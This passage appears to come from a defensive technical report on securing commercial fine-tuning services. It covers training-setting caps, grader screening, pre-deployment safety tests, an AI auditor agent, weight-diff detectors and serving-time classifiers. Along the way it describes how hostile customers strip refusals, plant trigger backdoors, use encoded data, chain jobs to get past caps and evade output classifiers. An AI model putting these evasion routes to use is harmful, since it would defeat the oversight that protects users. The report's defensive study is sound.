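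These filtering experiments all used ordinary public datasets, so they don't show how well the scores would work against a customer who knows about the screening and writes data to get past it.

### Larger models and commercial services

Few of the filtering results extend to large models. Li and colleagues tested LARF on medical questions with three models between 32 and 72 billion parameters. Compared with random removal, it lowered the rate of the most harmful answers from 56.5% to 55.8% on Llama 3 70B, from 36.5% to 36.0% on Qwen2.5 32B, and from 26.3% to 20.3% on Qwen2.5 72B. Only the improvement on Qwen2.5 72B is noticeable. The ranking by He and colleagues carried over from a 7-billion-parameter model to a 13-billion-parameter one, which is still small by current standards.

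The researchers tested these methods on open-weight models outside any commercial fine-tuning service, so the results don't establish how well the methods would work on real customers' files. Microsoft's guide describes a content filter and tests of the tuned model, but neither counts as effect-based screening. OpenAI describes its data check only briefly and doesn't say whether the check estimates the data's effect as well as examining its content.

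## Limiting the customer's control over training

A dataset that badly weakens a model's refusals under one set of training settings may leave them mostly intact under another. The provider decides which settings customers can change, so it can prevent some accidental damage without rejecting any data. It also decides how much of the training run customers can see and, in reinforcement fine-tuning, how they can score the model's answers.

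### What each setting does

| Setting | What it controls | Who chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Size of each weight update | Customer, as a multiplier on the provider's own rate |
| Epochs | Number of passes through the data | Customer |
| Batch size | Examples behind each update | Customer |
| Beta (preference tuning only) | Penalty for moving away from a reference model | Customer |
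| Adapter rank | Number of independent directions in which a large matrix can change | Not on OpenAI's list for preference tuning |
| Grader (reinforcement fine-tuning only) | Which answers become more likely | Customer |

For preference tuning, OpenAI lets customers set the learning-rate multiplier, number of epochs, batch size and beta. Microsoft's *Create a fine-tuning job* describes similar settings, with "auto" as the default. The ranges can be wide. Bump.sh's *Create fine-tuning job*, a third-party copy of OpenAI's specification from September 2025, allows any batch size from 1 to 256, so a customer with 1,000 examples could choose anywhere from four to 1,000 updates per epoch.

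These settings work together. Most fine-tuning uses a version of an optimizer called Adam, which moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at most in one update. With N examples, E epochs, batch size B and learning rate η,

largest movement of any weight ≈ η × E × N / B

Suppose the insurer trains on 1,000 letters for three epochs, with a batch size of 10 and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. That makes 300 updates, so no weight moves by much more than 0.006. The actual movement is usually far smaller, because updates partly cancel out. A batch size of 100 would cut the limit to 0.0006.

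Adapter rank restricts the direction of the weight change more than its size. A rank-8 adapter can change each matrix in only eight independent directions, but the change in each direction can be large. Beta constrains the model's answers. According to OpenAI's *Fine Tuning*, a higher beta gives more weight to the penalty for differences between the model in training and the reference model. A provider could require a minimum beta, but this would protect the base model's refusals only if the original base model is the reference.

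### How much safety better settings preserve

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that poorly chosen training settings cause much of the safety loss that other researchers had blamed on harmless data. They tuned small open-weight models on Dolly, Alpaca and similar datasets while varying the learning rate, batch size and number of epochs. They also varied gradient accumulation, which adds up the gradients from several batches before each update, so it acts much like a larger batch. They trained models with gentler settings for more epochs so that those models had time to learn the task.

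The table compares the results of training on Dolly with ordinary settings and with the best settings found. The disguised requests come from WildJailbreak, a collection of prompts designed to stop a model from refusing.

| Model | Plain harmful requests answered | Disguised harmful requests answered | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 16.0% → 4.6% | 57.5% → 48.9% | 80.5% → 74.8% |
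| Qwen2.5 3B | 63.5% → 13.3% | 83.1% → 66.7% | 88.6% → 80.0% |
| Phi-3 3B | 49.0% → 18.3% | 80.0% → 65.7% | 82.9% → 77.6% |

Better settings cut harmful answers to plain requests by 63% to 79%, a large reduction for a safeguard that needs no extra data. They cut harmful answers to disguised requests by only 15% to 20%. All three models also answered fewer harmless prompts, so part of the improvement probably comes from the models refusing more prompts of all kinds.

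Task performance held up fairly well. On MT-Bench, a test of how well a model follows instructions, Llama's score rose from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10 with the Dolly data. With Alpaca, the score fell from 4.98 to 4.67, and the better settings cut the harmful-answer rate from 18.5% to 8.1%.

The learning rate seems to matter most. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, Llama's refusals weakened early and stayed weak however long it trained. At 2 × 10⁻⁵, the harmful-answer rate fell from 15.6% to 8.6%, with similar or better task scores. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) also found that harmfulness rose to a plateau once the learning rate exceeded 5 × 10⁻⁵. Batch size had a less regular effect in that paper, with the most harm at intermediate values, so larger batches aren't reliably safer.

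Gentle training helps, probably because refusals are more fragile than general ability. When Kim and colleagues added random noise to a model's weights, its refusals disappeared at a noise level where task performance was still declining slowly. They also found that models whose weights had moved further from the original tended to answer harmful requests more often.

These gains may be smaller on a commercial service. The 16.0% rate came from training all of Llama's weights. With LoRA, which Microsoft already uses, the rate was 3.7%, so better settings could prevent less damage. The researchers also tried many settings and picked the best, whereas a provider has to choose limits before it sees a customer's results.

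Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) are less optimistic. In *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, they derive theoretical limits on how much safety a model can keep while gaining a new ability. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' findings, since their best settings still left Phi-3 answering 18.3% of plain harmful requests. Careful training can reduce the loss of safety without eliminating the trade-off.

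A learning-rate cap can also be too low. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) studied safety training and found the best balance at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. At 1 × 10⁻⁶, the models stayed substantially less safe. A strict cap could therefore stop a customer from repairing a model's refusals.

### Correcting the updates

Instead of making every update smaller, a provider can remove the part of an update that harms safety. A method called A-GEM compares the customer's gradient g with the gradient ∇S of the safety loss. If their dot product is negative, it replaces g with

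g′ = g − (g · ∇S / ‖∇S‖²) ∇S

In the earlier two-weight model, ∇S is (2, 1) and the harmful example B has gradient (−2, 1). Their dot product is −3 and ‖∇S‖² is 5, so g′ = (−2, 1) + 0.6 × (2, 1) = (−0.8, 1.6). The dot product of g′ and ∇S is zero, so a small step no longer harms safety, and the model still learns something from B.

In Kim and colleagues' test on Llama and Dolly, A-GEM cut the rate of answers to plain harmful requests to 0.6%. But the MT-Bench score fell from 4.46 to 3.81, and the share of harmless prompts answered fell from 80.5% to 67.6%. Mixing safety examples into the training data lowered the MT-Bench score less, to 4.30, but the harmful-answer rate was 4.8%, about the same as with good settings alone.

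The provider has to recalculate the safety gradient as the weights change. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that a single example is enough to estimate it, so the correction would require much less computation.

Kim and colleagues' own method keeps a running average of the weights during training. It had the best overall balance in their tests, with a harmful-answer rate of 2.7% and an MT-Bench score of 4.33. Their explanation that the average preserves the original model is less convincing, because with the setting that worked best, their formula leaves the original weights as less than a millionth of the average after ten updates. A provider should reproduce the result before relying on it.

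### Customers who work around a cap

Conservative training settings can stop some small hostile fine-tuning jobs. Kim and colleagues trained Llama on ten examples written to make it more obedient. The model answered 45.8% of harmful requests after training with ordinary settings and none after training with the best settings. The experiment didn't test a customer who knew about the limits and adapted to them.

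Such a customer could use more data. In the formula above, ten times as many examples allow ten times as much movement, even if the learning rate, epochs and batch size stay within their caps. The customer could also run more jobs. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a job can start from a previously tuned model, so a limit on each job doesn't limit the total movement.

A provider can close both gaps by measuring the tuned model's distance from the original base model across all the jobs in a chain. This would inconvenience some honest customers. If the insurer updated its model every month, it would eventually use up its allowance and have to retrain from the base model on all its data.

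Even a limit on total distance leaves room for harm, because direction matters too. For small changes,

increase in safety loss ≤ ‖∇S‖ × ‖Δθ‖

In the two-weight model, ‖∇S‖ is about 2.24, so moving the weights a distance of 0.1 can raise the safety loss by up to about 0.22. Moving them the same distance at right angles to ∇S barely changes it. A hostile customer tries to raise the safety loss as much as possible, while an honest customer's data usually moves the weights in a direction between these two. Any limit loose enough for honest customers to train a model on a difficult task is therefore likely to let a hostile one weaken refusals.

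In a survey of fine-tuning security, Li and colleagues list developing defenses that hold across training configurations as an open problem. Caps are best treated as protection against accidents. On a service for open-weight models, they can't do much more than that, because customers can train the same model elsewhere.

### Limiting feedback from training

*Fun-tuning* (Labunets et al., 2025) showed that the loss values a fine-tuning service reports can leak information useful for attacking the base model. Google responded by raising the minimum learning rate on its Gemini API and requiring a batch size of at least 4, so that customers could no longer match reported losses to individual examples.

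OpenAI began enforcing a minimum learning-rate multiplier of 10⁻⁵ around January 2025. The researchers hadn't sent OpenAI a report and didn't know why it made the change. Honest customers lose almost nothing, because training at a hundred-thousandth of the normal rate would hardly change a model. The minimum doesn't protect the model's refusals, because that requires a maximum learning rate.

*Fun-tuning* is pessimistic about such restrictions, because datasets of different sizes need different learning rates and low rates often make training more stable. That is a good argument against a high minimum learning rate, but a weak one against a minimum far below any useful rate. The batch-size rule has a more noticeable drawback for small datasets, since a customer with 12 examples gets three updates per epoch instead of 12.

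A provider could also round the reported losses, average them over many updates or hold them back until the job ends. Developers use these numbers to spot a failing job and stop it, so with a delay they might pay for training they would have cancelled. Averages over a large validation set would preserve most of the useful information, since developers care more about the trend than about the loss at any single update.

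Limiting repeated tiny jobs would also help, because exploiting the leak takes dozens of them. But the limit could obstruct honest developers, who need 27 jobs to try every combination of three learning rates, three batch sizes and three numbers of epochs. The provider could reduce the need for such searches by testing settings itself and offering safe defaults. It could also limit only jobs that barely change the model, which developers have little reason to repeat.

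### Restricting the grader

In reinforcement fine-tuning, the grader largely determines what the model learns. Microsoft accepts graders that compare text, graders that ask another model for a score, and graders written in Python. It runs Python graders under tight limits:

| Resource | Limit |
|---|---|
| Network | No access |
| Running time | 2 minutes |
| Code size | 256 KB |
| Memory | 2 GB |
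| Disk space | 1 GB |
| Processor | 1 core |
| Libraries | 16, in fixed versions |

These limits protect Microsoft's machines and stop the code from sending data elsewhere, but they don't restrict what the grader rewards. A few lines of Python that give bad medical advice a high score would meet all of them. Wang and colleagues found that rewarding wrong answers can make a model broadly misaligned.

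Microsoft's guide doesn't describe any check of what a grader rewards. OpenAI screens the prompts and tests the finished model, but its guide doesn't mention screening the grader either. Either company may run undocumented checks.

A provider could screen a grader by running it on pairs of answers to the same harmful request, one harmful and one a refusal. If the harmful answers score higher on average, training with that grader may weaken the model's refusals. This test would also flag many graders whose authors meant no harm, because a grader that rewards detail will usually score a short refusal lower. In that case, the provider's best response is to warn the customer and add training prompts for which refusing earns a high score.

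Some types of grader are easier to review than others. The instructions for a model-based grader are ordinary text, so a content filter can check them. Microsoft also lets customers combine several graders with a formula. The formula can subtract scores as well as add them, so a reviewer has to read all of it to know whether the combined grader rewards or penalizes a quality.

Microsoft is also privately testing graders that run on a remote server. These would suit customers whose scoring depends on private data or another programming language, but Microsoft couldn't inspect the scoring rule. It would still see each answer and its score, and could check whether harmful answers tend to get high scores.

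OpenAI already records the prompts, answers and grader scores at each validation step, which a reviewer could use for such a check. Customers can use the same records to look for reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing the task properly. However, OpenAI displays these records on an evaluation platform that it plans to shut down on 30 November 2026, more than a month before the last customers become unable to start new jobs.

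Spending limits offer little protection. Microsoft pauses a reinforcement fine-tuning job when its cost reaches $5,000, but the customer can resume it with no further cost limit. The provider could still use the pause to examine what the grader has been rewarding.

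## Testing the tuned model before it is served

Testing a tuned model before it is served can catch a loss of refusals, whatever caused it. OpenAI and Microsoft both run such a test automatically after training and block any model that fails.

### What OpenAI and Microsoft test

OpenAI tests a finished model in 13 categories: violence, hate, hateful threats, threatening harassment, illicit advice, sexual content, sexual content involving minors, self-harm instructions, expressions of intent to self-harm, propaganda, advice that violates OpenAI's policies, and two grades of sensitive data. Each category has its own pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks the model if too many examples in any one category fail. The customer gets a message naming the failed categories, which can help in choosing extra training data.

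The same test applies to reinforcement fine-tuning. When a customer pauses one of these jobs, OpenAI saves a snapshot of the model and screens it before the customer can use it. OpenAI doesn't bill for the time safety tests take.

Supervised jobs also produce usable checkpoints, one from each of the last three epochs. OpenAI's guide describes testing the final model but doesn't mention testing each checkpoint. An earlier checkpoint may be less safe than the final model. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found that safety generally got worse in the first two epochs and then improved.

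Microsoft simulates a conversation with the tuned model and checks the answers for violence, sexual content, self-harm, and hate and unfairness. If the rate of harmful answers is too high, Microsoft tells the customer which categories the model failed and doesn't charge for the training run. Customers can't change the thresholds. Microsoft keeps only the verdict, "deployable or not deployable".

Neither company's guide gives the number of test prompts or the thresholds, so the choice of categories is easier to judge. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on ordinary data weakened refusals about malware and fraud especially badly. Neither subject fits neatly into Microsoft's four categories, so a model that had become willing to help with fraud might pass Microsoft's tests. OpenAI's illicit category comes closer to covering both subjects.

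### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to a share p of all requests of some kind, and the provider tests it on n of them chosen at random. The chance of seeing no harmful answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that brings this chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a model fails none of the n prompts in a test, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Qi and colleagues' test has 30 prompts in each category, so a model with no failures in a category could still have a failure rate of about 10% there. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 prompts per category, or 39,000 for 13 categories. The limit applies only to requests like the ones in the test.

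Testing more categories creates more chances to block a sound model by mistake. If each of 13 categories has a 1% false-positive rate and the mistakes are independent, the share of sound models that fail at least one category is

1 − 0.99¹³ ≈ 0.12

With four categories, the share of models wrongly blocked would be about 4%. The real figure for 13 categories is probably somewhat below 12%, because a model that narrowly fails one category is more likely to fail another. To keep wrongful blocks to 1% overall under the same assumptions, a provider would need a false-positive rate of about 0.08% in each category.

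The table shows how this trades off against detection, assuming that a sound model fails 2% of the prompts in every category and a damaged model fails 10% in one of them.

| Prompts per category | Failures that block the model | Sound models blocked (13 categories) | Damaged category detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 18% | 94% |
| 100 | 7 | 5% | 88% |
| 100 | 8 | 1% | 79% |
| 400 | 20 | Under 1% | Over 99.9% |

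With 100 prompts, the provider must either block many honest customers or miss many damaged models. With 400, it can nearly avoid both problems. The larger test requires generating and scoring 5,200 answers, which should be affordable for most jobs.

Repeated attempts also weaken a small test. If a damaged model has a 21% chance of passing, as in the third row, a customer who trains it five times has a 69% chance of getting at least one copy approved. The provider can prevent this by combining the results from repeated jobs on the same data instead of judging each job separately.

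### Why the base model is the right comparison

A provider that sets a fixed limit on harmful answers holds customers responsible for flaws in the base model. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tuned four small Llama and Qwen models on tasks such as school math, then sent them 1,840 harmful prompts and used Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, to classify the answers. Before tuning, Qwen 3 4B gave harmful answers to 27.0% of the prompts, and math training cut this to 8.5%. Llama 3.1 8B went from 5.1% to 6.9%. An 8% limit would have blocked the tuned Qwen model, which had become much safer, and allowed the tuned Llama model, which had become slightly less safe.

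Comparing the two models prompt by prompt also makes the test more sensitive. Suppose both answer the same 400 prompts. The tuned model gives harmful answers to 20 prompts that the base model refused, and refuses 4 that the base model answered. Its failure rate has risen by only 4 percentage points. But if training had made no difference on average, a change in either direction would be equally likely, and the chance that at least 20 of the 24 changes would be for the worse is

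Σₖ₌₂₀²⁴ C(24, k) / 2²⁴ ≈ 0.0008

The calculation excludes the other 376 prompts, so a high failure rate in the base model doesn't hide the damage. As with limits on weight changes, the provider should compare the tuned model with the original base model, even if the customer started from a previously tuned one.

The provider still needs an absolute limit for severe harms, because a tuned model can be no worse than its base model and still be too harmful to serve. OpenAI and Microsoft describe only absolute limits. Microsoft separately offers customers a tool that compares base and tuned models side by side, with ready-made safety evaluators. This could help the insurer notice an accidental loss of safety, but a customer who wants a harmful model has no reason to use it.

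Fine-tuning can raise a model's rate of harmful answers on some prompts and lower it on others. After Vishnubhotla and colleagues tuned Llama 3.1 8B on school math, it gave harmful answers much less often than the base model on a benchmark called SORRY-Bench, but more often on a set of plainly malicious prompts from BeaverTails. A single overall score would hide this difference, so the provider should compare each category of prompts separately.

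### How sampling and judging change the score

A language model usually picks each token partly at random, so one answer per prompt is a noisy sample of what customers will see. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the model picks the most likely token each time.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured this noise by sending 876 harmful prompts to four open-weight models at four temperatures, with five random seeds at each temperature. Between 18% and 28% of the prompts, depending on the model, got a different verdict in at least one of the 20 runs. The possible verdicts were refusal, partial help and full compliance, so not every change was from safe to dangerous. At temperature 0, verdicts still changed for 5% to 12% of the prompts, partly because the judge was inconsistent.

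For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the majority verdict 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen recommends one answer per prompt at temperature 0, three at low temperatures, and ten when the test mixes temperatures. Stability also varied by subject, with unstable verdicts for 89% of requests for copyrighted material and none of the 15 requests about self-harm.

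Larsen's models had no extra customer training, and test results may vary even more for tuned models. When Fraser and colleagues ran the same safety test five times on each model, the results generally varied more for tuned models than for the base models. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 made the tuned Llama models less safe on average but had no clear effect on the Mistral ones. A provider therefore can't rely on the base model alone to decide how many times to repeat a test, and it should test at the temperatures customers are allowed to use.

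The system prompt also affects a model's score, as Qi and colleagues' results for untuned models showed. A provider should at least test with the system prompt in the customer's training file, because the customer will probably use it with the finished model. It should also test the base model with that prompt, so that comparing the two models isolates the effect of the training.

Automated judges are another source of error because they can make a harmless, narrowly trained model look dangerous. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues tuned Qwen 3 4B on multiple-choice science questions, its measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27.0% to 48.7%. But one of the tuned copies answered most safety questions with a meaningless single character, and Llama Guard labeled many of those answers unsafe. The model had lost the ability to hold a conversation, which is a different problem from complying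 with harmful requests.

This affects honest customers who tune models for classification, an important group, since OpenAI's guide lists that use first for supervised fine-tuning. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring the perplexity of the answers alongside their safety, because high perplexity can indicate that the answers are incoherent. The provider could also rewrite the harmful prompts as multiple-choice questions, to match the format in which the customer will use the model.

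### What a fixed test misses

A model can pass a test without gaming it and still misbehave in a context that the test doesn't include. For example, Dubiński and colleagues' GPT-4o model misbehaved mainly when asked for a code-like format, so a larger number of ordinary questions would not have revealed the problem.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) points out that small changes to a prompt can greatly change the answer, so a careful audit has to try many variations. For a hosted service, the obvious source of variations is the customer's training file. The provider can present its standard harmful requests with the system prompt, wording and output format used in that file.

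A fixed test also misses harms outside its categories, such as bad car-maintenance advice or insecure code. The biased loan model described earlier would need a test that changes only an applicant's district and compares the decisions. No standard list of dangerous requests includes such a test, so someone has to read the customer's data and decide what could go wrong.

### An AI agent that audits the job

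Egler and colleagues gave this work to an AI agent in October 2025. Their auditor, built on Claude Sonnet 4, could use six tools:

- read individual training examples
- get a summary of the whole training file from a smaller model
- send any prompt to the base model and the tuned model, and compare the answers
- run Qi and colleagues' 330 harmful prompts
- run the same prompts after adapting them to what it had found in the training data
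- write and run Python code

The auditor chose which tools to use and in what order, then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10. The provider would hold any job that scored above a set threshold.

The researchers tested it on 13 models made by tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service. Eight came from attacks described in earlier research. Two of these stopped refusing requests under a particular system prompt, two used encoded data, and two had learned to write insecure code, one of them only when a trigger phrase appeared. The seventh had trained on number sequences from a misaligned teacher model, and the eighth on a file in which 1% of the examples were adversarial.

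The five harmless models were trained on the general datasets Alpaca and HelpSteer, protein data, text in Kashmiri, and the insecure code that Betley and colleagues had rewritten for teaching. The auditor examined every model 20 times with each set of tools, for more than 1,400 audits in total. The table shows how often the auditor detected the harmful models.

| Tools available | No false positives | 1% false positives | 5% false positives |
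|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 330 prompts only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data and questions to both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Same, plus adapted prompts | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Same, plus file summary and Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The row for the standard prompts shows roughly how well a fixed test can detect these attacks. With the full set of tools, the auditor detected almost three times as many attacks at the same 1% false-positive rate. Adapting the prompts to the training data made the largest difference. The file summary helped the auditor find the few adversarial examples hidden in a large dataset, which it otherwise missed. The auditor detected every kind of attack at least once, but did worst on the model trained on number sequences.

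The false-positive figures are much less certain. The auditor examined the harmless models only 100 times with each set of tools, so a 1% rate means one wrong verdict. In the last row of the table, avoiding that one verdict would cut detection from 56.2% to 6.2%. The 100 audits covered just five models. Even if the auditor had reliably approved all five, it could still reject up to 45% of other honest customers' models, according to the earlier formula. Five varied models are a reasonable start for research, but a provider would need hundreds of real jobs to set a threshold.

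Running several audits made the results more reliable. Egler and colleagues had ten auditors examine each tuned model, but the auditors could only inspect the training data and question the original and tuned models. A lead auditor then read their reports, investigated further and gave the final score. This method detected 49.4% of the attacks with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single auditor with the same tools.

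One audit with those tools took several minutes and cost about $1, while the average training job cost $120. Ten audits and a lead auditor would cost somewhat more than $10, which a provider could reasonably spend on jobs that look suspicious.

The auditor had trouble with mild, accidental losses of safety. As it gained tools for questioning the models, it became better at finding weakened refusals in harmless jobs, such as the Alpaca one, and gave some of them high risk scores. Egler and colleagues counted these as false positives because nobody had tried to make the models harmful, but the auditor was sometimes right that the model had become less safe. A provider would do better to ask for two scores, one for how much safety the model has lost and one for whether the loss looks deliberate. A high score on the first alone would justify a warning or a repair, but not an accusation against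 the customer.

Egler and colleagues also point out that a strong enough auditor can get past the refusals of an ordinary model. The auditor should therefore try each successful prompt on the base model too, and count it against the customer only if the base model refuses.

Attackers might also evade the audit deliberately. The researchers failed to distract their own auditor with misleading data, but they expect a more skilled attacker might succeed. Newer models than Claude Sonnet 4 would probably make better auditors, though the experiments don't show by how much. At the published detection and false-positive rates, a provider with 10,000 jobs, 10 of them malicious, would catch about 6 and wrongly flag about 100. Providers should therefore use an audit like this to select jobs for human review rather than to reject them automatically.

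### Comparing the models without relying on test questions

In 2026, several research groups proposed looking directly at what changed between the base model and the tuned one. This suits a hosted service because the provider has both sets of weights.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, developed a method called TRACE that never runs the customer's model. The provider first tunes copies of the base model on three kinds of data: harmful answers, refusals and ordinary tasks. It averages the weight changes for each kind, then combines refusals and ordinary tasks into one harmless reference. For a new job, it finds the mixture of the two references that best matches the customer's weight change ΔW:

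ΔW ≈ a × (harmful reference) + b × (harmless reference), with a, b ≥ 0

score = a / (a + b)

If a is 0.3 and b is 0.9, the score is 0.25. In tests on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, a higher share of harmful examples reliably produced a higher score, though a score of 0.25 doesn't mean that a quarter of the data is harmful. Four to eight copies for each kind of data were enough to come close to the full method's accuracy, and the provider could reuse them for every job on the same base model.

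In tests by Bao and colleagues, TRACE gave a randomly chosen harmful job a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one 98.8% of the time when both jobs used the same harmful prompts but one trained the model to comply and the other to refuse. The figure was almost 100% on new data unrelated to the references. Scores also tended to be higher for models that were easier to attack, which supports the idea that TRACE detects a real loss of safety.

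TRACE, however, scored 23.2%, much worse than guessing, on models that misbehave only after a trigger phrase. Its score rose to 72.1% after the researchers added reference copies with the same kind of trigger. The method therefore detects changes similar to the examples it is given. Its main experiments also used openly harmful answers in plain text, which a filter on the training file would probably have flagged, so they don't show whether TRACE can detect training on encoded or harmless-looking data, where a provider most needs help. Bao and colleagues tested models of up to 32 billion parameters and did not cover reinforcement fine-tuning.

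*CANARY* (2026), which describes a rival method that also compares the two checkpoints, reports perfect separation on four kinds of model when only 1% of the training data was bad. Bao and colleagues got just 66% to 73% with that method in their own tests. The two papers used different conditions, so a provider would have to test both methods on its own jobs.

A simpler approach is to have a language model read answers from both versions and describe how they differ. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) tried this on a Qwen model with emergent misalignment. The language model correctly reported that the tuned version gave harmful, unethical or risky advice, and a more complicated method based on the models' activations produced the same finding. Both also detected harmless side effects, such as changes in how clearly the answers were organized.

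The main obstacle for a provider is that harmless training also changes the model, which is what every customer pays for. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) compares the answers and next-token probabilities of the original and tuned models to find planted bias. It reports that changes from harmless training are hard to distinguish from malicious ones. The method can also wrongly flag words that the model learned from a legitimate task.

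*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which compares the models' internal activations, reports no false discoveries when the models did not differ meaningfully. That is a useful check, but a provider also needs to know how often the method flags a model that has changed a lot for good reasons.

Human experts also struggle with this task. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes a contest in which auditors had to identify models that deliberately performed badly on certain tasks. They classified only one of the five models correctly. The paper's method compares the next-token scores of the original and tuned models to infer what the training was for, which could give a human reviewer a starting point.

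Once a reviewer suspects a particular behavior, further training can test the suspicion. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours* trained between 3% and 25% of a model's parameters to produce the behavior and measured how quickly the model learned. Models that already had the behavior hidden needed fewer training steps than models that had never shown it. Training too many parameters made this difference disappear. The provider would run this test on a throwaway copy, so it wouldn't affect the model the customer receives.

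### When the test itself changes

A customer's model can fail because the provider has changed its safety test. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer on OpenAI's forum described tuning GPT-4.1 mini to turn questions about data analysis into step-by-step plans. When a new model failed OpenAI's safety test, the customer reran an older dataset that had passed, using the same seed and settings, and this time it failed. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to prevent the problem from recurring, and advised waiting a day or two before resubmitting rejected jobs.

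The same job can pass and then fail by chance, even if the test hasn't changed. If chance alone blocked 12% of sound models, about one in nine customers who ran the same job twice would see this. The reply makes a fault on OpenAI's side the more likely explanation here, but it doesn't say whether the prompts, the judge, the thresholds or something else had changed.

A provider can detect this kind of drift by rerunning the test on a set of control models whenever it changes the prompts or the judge. The set would include the untouched base model, several tuned models known to be sound, and several known to be damaged. If the sound models started to fail, or the damaged ones started to pass, the provider would know about the problem before any customer did.

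Recording the failure rate in each category and the test version along with the verdict would also help. Microsoft keeps only the verdict, which doesn't show whether a model passed easily or narrowly. With the full record, a provider that tightened its test could start by retesting the models already in use that had come closest to failing.

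## Classifiers that customer training cannot change

A customer's training job changes the weights of the tuned model but not those of a separate classifier that runs at serving time. Even if training on the insurer's data removed every refusal from its model, the classifier would give a threat or a weapon recipe the same score as before. It can therefore catch harmful answers that the earlier checks didn't cover, including answers to prompts that nobody tried in the pre-serving test.

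Customer training can still change the text that the classifier receives. For example, a model that has learned a private code can write answers that an ordinary classifier can't interpret. A classifier with fixed weights gives the same verdict each time it receives the same text, but that verdict can be wrong.

### From prompt to answer

Let x be a prompt and y the tuned model's answer. One classifier gives the prompt a harm score c_in(x), and another gives the answer a score c_out(x, y) in light of the prompt. The provider serves the answer only if

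c_in(x) < t_in and c_out(x, y) < t_out

where t_in and t_out are the provider's thresholds. Suppose both are 0.7, and a claimant asks the insurer's chatbot for a firm letter to a witness. The prompt scores 0.2, so it goes to the tuned model. The model drafts a letter that threatens the witness's family, the answer scores 0.9, and the claimant gets an error message instead. If the claimant had openly asked for a threat, the prompt might have scored 0.8 and the tuned model would never have run.

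The answer check matters more for a tuned model than for its base model. An emergently misaligned model can suggest a bank robbery to someone who asked how to make money, and no prompt classifier could reasonably block that question.

Most chatbots stream their answers, showing the first words while the model is still writing the rest. The provider then has to score the unfinished answer repeatedly. It releases the token yₖ only if every score so far has stayed below the threshold:

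max over j ≤ k of c_out(x, y₁…yⱼ) < t_out

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained a classifier for this purpose at Anthropic. After each token, it predicts whether the complete answer will be harmful, so it can stop some answers before the worst part. Stopping an answer also depends on the software around the classifier. During their tests, a fault in that software let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer, and this at first looked like a failure of the classifier.

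Providers also have to choose between delaying streamed text to check it and risking that users see harmful text. By default, Microsoft holds back streamed text and releases it in chunks. Customers can instead choose an asynchronous filter, which adds no delay but may flag harmful text up to about 1,000 characters late. That is roughly 170 words, enough for a short set of instructions. When Microsoft described this option in 2023, it warned that some harmful text could get through and limited the option to approved customers. It is now open to everyone. Amazon also scans chunks before sending them by default, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* (2026). Holding text back is safer for a tuned model, because a model with weakened refusals is less likely to stop by itself.

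### Three places to put the check

A separate classifier is usually a fairly small model trained on labeled examples. It can protect a model that the defender cannot retrain or inspect, as the survey *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) points out, and it can serve many applications. A provider could use one classifier for thousands of tuned models. But a new policy or subject requires new data and retraining, according to *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026).

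The provider could instead ask an unmodified copy of the base model to judge each exchange against written rules. If it uses adapters, it already has this copy in memory and only needs to run it without the customer's adapter. It can change the rules by editing the instructions. But a large judge is expensive. A model needs about two calculations per weight for each token, so

added computing ≈ (judge's weights / tuned model's weights) × share of traffic judged

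Having a full-size copy of the base model read every exchange roughly doubles the computing, while a classifier one-tenth the size adds about 10%. Sharma and colleagues compared their trained classifiers with a general Claude model given only instructions or examples. The trained classifiers blocked more attacks, refused fewer harmless requests and cost less to run. For a well-defined harm, a specialist classifier therefore looks better than a copy of the base model.

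A check inside the tuned model takes even less compute. The provider can ask the model to judge its own answer, or attach a probe to its activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 calculations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

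The formulas for the verdict v show why training can change an internal check:

- Separate classifier: v = g(x, y; φ)
- Tuned model judging itself: v = f(x, y; θ + Δθ)
- Probe: v = σ(w · h(x, y; θ + Δθ) + b)

The customer's data determine Δθ, the change in the tuned model's weights. The separate classifier's formula doesn't include Δθ, because the classifier's weights φ stay fixed. When the tuned model judges its own answers, Δθ affects the whole verdict, so a dataset could train the model to approve harmful answers. With a probe, the provider controls w and b, but training changes the activations h, and even a benign fine-tuning job could shift them enough to make the score unreliable.

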